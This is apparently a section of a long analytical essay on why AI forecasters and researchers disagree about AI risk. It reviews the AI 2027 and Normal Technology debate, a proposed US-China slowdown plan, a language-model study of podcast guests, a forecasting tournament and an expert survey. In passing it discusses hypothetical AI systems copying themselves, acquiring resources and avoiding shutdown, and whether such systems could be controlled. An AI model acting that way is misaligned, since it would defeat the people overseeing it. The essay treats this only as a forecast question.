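Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, used to write a newsletter called *AI Snake Oil*, mostly about AI's present and near-term effects. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they have since turned to AI's longer-term future and renamed the newsletter to reflect this. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

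In the same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published "AI 2027" with colleagues including Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. In their scenario, AI takes over AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and superintelligence soon follows.

Members of both groups attended a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term. They were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the magazine Asterisk published that November. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points on which they agree, many of them with reservations.

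Some of the shared claims are easy to agree on because they set only a minimum. One claim in the statement is that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Someone who expects AI to be only that important can accept this, and so can someone who expects machines to surround the sun with solar collectors.

They also agree that "strong AGI" will probably not arrive before 2029. The statement defines this as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The AI 2027 authors agree "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Someone could agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%.

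Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all, but they don't accept that premise. The critics of 2012 often argued with the institute in the same way, granting its premise for the sake of argument.

The forecasts themselves clash in several places.

| Question | AI 2027 authors | Normal Technology authors |
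|---|---|---|
| Will strong AGI arrive within a decade? | More likely than not | No |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other bottlenecks limit it |
| When will AI reliably book a flight? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| Do high benchmark scores mean AI can soon do the job? | For some benchmarks, they are important evidence | No |

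The first row contains the clearest contradiction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. That is incompatible with expecting machines to do virtually everything better and more cheaply by 2035.

### Is it only about the word "AGI"?

Part of the argument about AGI is about wording. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and think nobody could create it in a laboratory alone. Suppose a company builds a machine that could learn any office job after a year of practice. Two people could agree about everything the machine can do, yet one might say that AGI had arrived while the other waited until the machine had done the practice.

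Setting the word aside, they do disagree about how long the practice would take. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's view that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. In his view, a self-driving car or an AI travel agent has to learn from mistakes made in real conditions. Its developers must wait for the data, and customers may not want it to practise on them. *AI 2027* argues that AI able to do its own research would get past such obstacles much sooner.

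Whether AI will achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is probably close to a crux for both groups. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it does. AI 2027's forecast of sudden acceleration depends on AI automating research.

Partial automation would be much less informative, because both groups expect it. They agree that when AI takes over one part of the research process, another part will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up, but not dramatically. A reader of the statement asked what would follow if AI did 60% to 70% of research tasks while people still supplied the creative ideas. That outcome would not favor either group's view.

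Their agreement about the next few years also makes the dispute harder to settle, because events that both groups expect won't be evidence for either side. Kapoor and colleagues say they are working together on measurements that would distinguish the two futures sooner.

### Policies they share

The last few points of the statement are about policy, and the two groups agree on a fair amount of it. Both think AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, although only AI 2027 expects that automating AI research could produce one. This is nearly the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind, and most of the items are specific enough to become law.

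They differ more about what to do if AI systems have the wrong goals. Everyone who signed the statement thinks alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other ways of controlling AI. AI 2027 predicts that those will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it treats alignment as extremely important. Both sides could support the same research budget today and still disagree about what will happen after it is spent.

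*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", lists six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor that the group rejects. Three are predictions: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict speed limits to its progress, and that people can control it without aligning it. A fourth, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", is partly about what the word means. The last two are closer to priorities, since they concern whether to put speculative risks aside and whether to prepare for risks that aren't immediate. Two people could both give a disaster a 5% chance and still disagree about whether to prepare for it or wait for better evidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone's choice between certain and extreme problems also comes up in this dispute.

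### What counts as slow

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project went further and said what governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group called its new scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in.

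The plan has four principles, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The two governments would prohibit any rapid intelligence explosion driven by automated research. Data centres that train the most advanced AI would publish what they were doing, including their training methods. Several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, so that nobody gained an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, the new computing power built under it would be destroyed, for instance with kill switches controlled by the rival country.

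Narayanan and Kapoor had already endorsed milder versions of some of this. They want more transparency, for example, but the joint statement asks for safety reports and audits and doesn't ask companies to publish their training methods. Both groups also say they want AI to "diffuse". In the joint statement, this means that ordinary businesses start using AI products. In Plan A, it means that several developers can build equally powerful systems, which someone who wants businesses to use AI could easily fear.

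"Slowdown" is just as ambiguous. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the world economy might double in size every year even under his plan, and Semafor quotes him as saying "we're not exactly de-growthers". Narayanan and Kapoor would find that growth astonishingly fast, because they expect AI to have gradual effects, like earlier technologies. They already expect slower progress than Plan A would permit, so they might think a ban on intelligence explosions forbids something that wasn't going to happen.

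Narayanan and Kapoor would have little objection to a harmless ban, but kill switches and a treaty between rival powers could themselves do harm. In their original essay of April 2025, they warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They preferred to make society more resilient. The joint statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and that omission is probably the most important policy difference between the two groups.

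Whether their recommendations conflict depends on how sure each group is. Suppose a treaty like Plan A would do 50 units of good if strong AGI is coming within a decade, and 5 units of harm if it isn't. The treaty is then worth having if the chance of strong AGI in that time is above 5/55, or about 9%. AI 2027 puts the chance above 50%, which favors the treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor should oppose it only if they put the chance below 9%, and they have acknowledged that "our whole thesis might be wrong". If the harm would be 20 units instead, the threshold rises to about 29%. Two people with very different estimates can therefore both support the treaty, while two with similar estimates can disagree about it if the threshold falls between them.

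A more modest proposal avoids much of the problem. Later in July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who doubts that a slowdown will be needed can still want those tools to exist. But the signatories would eventually have to argue about how fast AI development should be allowed to go.

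The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. This fits Kokotajlo and Narayanan well, but fits the people who argued about Plan A on LessWrong less well. Plan A would require researchers to publish new discoveries about AI. One commenter shared the plan's premise that superintelligence could come soon and be disastrous, but wanted to make spreading those discoveries a crime, because a more efficient method might let somebody build a superintelligence on modest hardware.

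One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked how a deal could last if both governments knew an efficient method and could each run it without the other finding out. The commenter accepted that this would be very bad, but thought any delay was worth having. They agreed about the danger and wanted AI to slow down, but disagreed about whether publishing the research would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

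## What studies of AI-risk disagreement have measured

The people who argued over Plan A chose to take part, as did the critics who commented on Dai's 2012 post, so arguments like theirs can show that a real disagreement exists but can't show how common it is. Researchers have tried to measure how common disagreement is with podcast interviews, an eight-week exercise for forecasters and a questionnaire.

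### Could one podcast guest believe both?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, automated the joint-acceptance test and applied it to the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, on which scientists, executives and other guests talk for two or three hours. They used almost all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two versions and wrote the final one. This produced 1,943 conclusions.

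The models also labelled each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. For three topics, Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same guest. For each pair, the models had to answer "can the same speaker hold both conclusions?" If the answer was yes, the pair did not count as a disagreement. The instructions also excluded pairs about different parts of a topic and pairs that differed only in emphasis.

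| | Existential risk | Employment | Social relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic conclusions | 87 | 66 | 36 |
| Pessimistic conclusions | 106 | 36 | 29 |
| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that one speaker could not hold | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |

On social relationships, three-quarters of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic views only look like disagreements. For example, one person can believe both that chatbots comfort lonely people and that addictive feeds pull people away from their friends. private_messaging saw the critics of 2012 in the same way. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists usually contradict each other.

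The 82% conflict rate comes only from pairs of an optimist and a pessimist. The 209 conclusions about existential risk, including 16 neutral ones, make 21,736 possible pairs, and the models compared fewer than half of them. If none of the other pairs conflicted, the rate for all pairs would be about 35%, though some of them surely do conflict. The LessWrong users who argued about whether to publish AI research were all afraid of superintelligence, so a study designed like this one would never have compared them. Dai's question was also about people who had rejected the same plan, so the 82% can't be used to answer it.

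The pairs also overlap heavily, since all 9,182 are drawn from only 193 conclusions. A guest who says AI will certainly kill everyone contradicts nearly every optimist on the list, so that one remark adds dozens of disagreements to the count. The high rate of disagreement may partly reflect how sweepingly people talk about extinction.

Koçak and colleagues also designed this step to miss as few disagreements as possible, so it probably flags some that don't exist. In a few pairs, the models classified the conclusions as incompatible but then found no conflicting premises. One of these pairs was the economist Paul Krugman and Andrew Ng. Krugman had concluded that today's automation is not a different kind of threat from earlier waves, and Ng that talk about aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. Someone could easily believe both, by thinking that automation is an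 old problem that deserves more attention than alignment. The models treated Ng's conclusion, which is mostly about priorities, as contradicting a claim about history.

Their main example is more convincing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that developers can manage them by improving AI gradually. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The point about guarantees is compatible with LeCun's view, since engineers manage the risk of a bridge collapsing without being able to guarantee that it will stand forever. But the two views contradict each other on what would happen if an AI system went rogue. LeCun expects good AI systems to defeat it, while Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second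 chance.

Two doctoral students checked some of the models' work by extracting the arguments from thirty summaries themselves, then reviewing what the models had extracted from the same summaries. Both accepted 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, and neither found anything made up. But they checked only whether the models had extracted each argument correctly, not whether two conclusions contradicted each other, which is what the 82% measures.

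For that step, Koçak and colleagues report only how often all three models agreed, which was 86.4% of the time on existential risk and 73.1% on social relationships. The models could share a bias. Checking would take fairly little work, since people could estimate the true rate to within about five percentage points by judging 200 pairs chosen at random.

### What the guests differed about

When two conclusions clashed, the models looked for the premises responsible and picked out the "root" differences, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. They sorted these differences into types, including causes (what leads to what) and forecasts (what will happen).

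| Root differences about | Existential risk | Employment | Social relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values or definitions (the remainder) | 15.2% | 6.9% | 40.1% |

Most of the disagreement about existential risk is what Stevenson called disagreement in belief, so evidence could in principle settle it. Plain facts made up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments but only 19.0% of the root differences, which suggests that the two sides accept many of the same facts but draw different conclusions from them.

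People often leave their values unstated, and researchers studying transcripts could mistake that silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the models infer the missing premises. The models inferred 42.5% of the value judgements, so the figures for values depend a good deal on these inferences. The social relationships debate is also small. Values played a larger part in it than the premises alone would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

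The disagreements classified as being about values probably include some differences of priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but differed over whether the gains would spread, which is a question about causes. They also differed over whether governments should treat the change as an emergency, which the models classified as a question about values. The models coded judgements about actions separately from judgements about outcomes, but Koçak and colleagues combined the two in the reported results. With separate figures, readers could have better estimated how many of these disputes were about what to do first.

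### Eight weeks of trying to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought the two sides of the AI-risk debate together. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, had put it at 0.38%. Ezra Karger, who worked on the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that such numbers are worth collecting because people who debate policy assume the risks are big enough to matter but hardly ever state the belief they are starting from.

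Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments for worrying. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the findings in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* the following year.

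"Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" reports an eight-week study of eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI. The participants read, forecast and argued online, with regular video calls between members of opposite groups. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

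The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the opposing arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. A few participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

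The size of the gap is weak evidence of how divided researchers are in general, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants whose views were far apart. The sceptics had given extinction less than a 1% chance, and the concerned participants were expected to give a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had its staff recommend many of the concerned group.

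The forecasters' records mostly cover geopolitical events up to two years ahead, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. This weakens a point made by one commenter on the institute's summary, who thought that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The point would be strong if the records covered questions like this one.

The 2022 tournament has since provided some evidence on how well the two groups forecast AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. However, the average probabilities include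 only advances that happened, so they favour anyone who gives high probabilities. Someone can also underestimate the pace of AI progress and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

### How much one answer would change

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. Rosenberg and colleagues compared these by calculating how much they expected each answer to change a person's view.

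In one of their examples, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her forecast to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Her uncertainty about the catastrophe can be measured as

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is her forecast. This is 0 when she is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. At the moment it is 0.722. The two forecasts she might hold in 2030, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, give an average of 0.707. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty, on average.

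Rosenberg and colleagues call that a relatively high score, and many popular talking points scored lower. In the data published by the Forecasting Research Institute, a participant with the alias Eve gave a catastrophe a 3% chance whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people by 2030, so Eve would have learned nothing from the answer. The median person in each group would also have learned nothing from finding out whether AI would speed up economic growth this decade or whether governments would require tests before companies released new models.

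One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could spread by itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The median sceptic gave such a discovery only a 1% chance, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The expected change has to be small for anyone who starts so low. Someone with consistent estimates who starts at 0.1% can't give themselves more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Several surprises together might shift estimates more than any one of them, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about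 combinations.

The concerned participants most wanted to know about progress on alignment, while the sceptics were more interested in learning about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An experiment that impressed one group might therefore not impress the other.

Both groups would have learned a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. If highly respected alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 6%, compared with about 32% if they didn't. Such a large shift may be sensible, since experts who change their minds have probably learned something. But if people in a group follow one another, their forecasts may share the kind of bias that worried Dai.

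### A thousand years, and a 1% chance

The groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as AI halving the population or making most people's lives miserable. The median concerned participant gave these outcomes a 40% chance and the median sceptic 30%.

That question changed both the period and the list of harms, so we can't be sure which change closed the gap. Another of their questions, whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, helps a little. The medians were 32% and 1%. The groups still disagreed about a less extreme disaster within this century, so the longer period probably closed most of the gap.

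The concerned group and the sceptics both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups disagree greatly about the size of the risk this century, but it's much less clear that they have different priorities. One of the eleven sceptics wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly considered even a 0.1% to 1% risk "frighteningly high". Another told the researchers that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

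Whether that is right depends on how much harm the policies themselves would do. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. Preventing it is worth 12 units to someone who gives it a 0.12% chance and 2,000 units to someone who gives it 20%. Both should support a measure that would prevent it while doing 5 units of harm. If the measure would do 500 units of harm, as a worldwide halt to AI development might, the sceptic should oppose it. People whose forecasts differ by a factor of more than a hundred could therefore agree to support better testing, but probably not MIRI's demand for a halt.

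### Concerned about a risk and calling it overstated

The same distinction helps explain two survey results that seem to conflict. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. Of those who rated his list of statements, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated".

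Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least 20% of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible. For example, someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, but keeps reading that it is 20%, can call the risk overstated and still want researchers to worry about it. Whether respondents call the risk overstated also depends on whose claims they have in mind, which the questionnaire didn't specify.

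A third statement, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", divided the respondents more evenly, with 42% agreeing. It combines a forecast with a priority, because agreeing means thinking both that AGI is a long way off and that this is a good enough reason not to worry. Someone who expects AGI in a hundred years but would start preparing today has to disagree, as does someone who expects it in five years.

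Field also asked whether safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", and only 17% agreed. This comes closest to asking whether the work does harm, but it would miss some of the people who think so. Raemon, for example, objected to commercially useful safety work because it speeds AI up. Raemon would presumably reject the statement, and Field would then have counted that as support for safety work.

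People who care about AI safety may have been more likely to reply to the survey, and very few respondents worked on AI safety. The safety researchers' average scores, such as 1.86, 4.29 and 3.57, are all multiples of 1/7, rounded to two decimal places, so probably only seven of them responded.

Field thinks some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. In his survey, 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to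 read about the subject.

The adversarial collaboration also counts against Field's explanation. Its sceptics knew the arguments well and hardly changed their views. Field randomly gave each of his respondents one of four short readings and found no clear effect on their opinions. If they were sceptical only because nobody had explained the problem to them, reading an excerpt by Stuart Russell should probably have changed their opinions more.

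### Ratings of the research itself

Koçak, Rosenberg, Field and their colleagues mostly measured what people think about AI risk, and learned much less about how those people would rank the work that might reduce it. Two of Field's respondents could answer every question identically and still recommend different projects, as the critics of 2012 did.

For *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers from industry, universities and civil society rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure. The survey's organisers multiplied the two ratings to get a score for each area's "promise". They could then rank the areas and see where the experts agreed.

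A donor can learn something from these scores about which areas experts would prioritize, but not whether the experts think work in those areas helps or harms. An expert could give an area a low score for importance because they think the work is useless or because they think it is dangerous. The experts could also all agree that an area is important and easy to make progress in, while some of them fear that the progress would bring dangerous AI sooner.

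Promise also leaves out how many people already work in an area. In the earlier example of Friendly AI and security, security would have ten times the promise, even though one more researcher would do more good in Friendly AI. Two experts could agree on every promise score and still recommend different areas for the next researcher if only one of them knew how many people worked in each.

The list contained only technical research. Hibbard thought the answer was regulation and Dai preferred uploading, so neither could have registered his main recommendation.

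### What a better survey would ask

A survey could find out much more by asking every respondent about every project, including the ones they would never recommend. The list should include laws and treaties as well as research. The organisers would need to define the catastrophe precisely, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, and describe any future AI by what it can do rather than calling it "AGI". For each project, they could then ask:

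- If everybody stopped this work today, and the money and staff went to nothing else, by how many percentage points would the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 rise or fall?
- How much would one more researcher change that chance, given how many there are already?
- How likely is the project to be finished in time, and how likely is the result to be safe if it is?

The first question has to allow negative answers. The answers should also be ranges, because a respondent who says "somewhere between −1 and +2" hasn't decided whether the project helps and shouldn't count as contradicting someone who says +1.

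The organisers should then ask which project a donor should fund next if the only aim were to prevent the catastrophe, and ask again letting respondents use their own standard. If two people give the same answer to the first question but different answers to the second, they probably want different things. A separate question about which project the respondent should work on personally would keep the mathematician and the engineer from appearing to disagree.

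The survey could look for cruxes by describing a few possible discoveries, such as proof that fixes fail later despite working in testing, and asking how each would change the respondent's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues did this for the risk of catastrophe, and a survey could do the same for the value of a project.

Even good answers would need careful counting. If 80 of 100 respondents think that a project helps and 20 think that it harms, that sounds like broad agreement, but 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 32%, disagree about whether it helps or harms. Reporting either 80% agreement or 32% disagreement would be accurate. Careless answers would add false disagreements. If everybody thought that the project helped, but each person had a 10% chance of ticking "harms" by mistake, 18% of the pairs would appear to disagree. Asking some of the questions again a month later would show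 how often people contradict themselves, and they will seem to contradict one another at least that often.

The same answers could test Dai's doubt about a shared fund. If the projects' effects roughly add up, the organisers could total each respondent's estimates of what more money would do for each project in the fund. If only five respondents in a hundred had negative totals, the organisers could ask those five which project they want removed.
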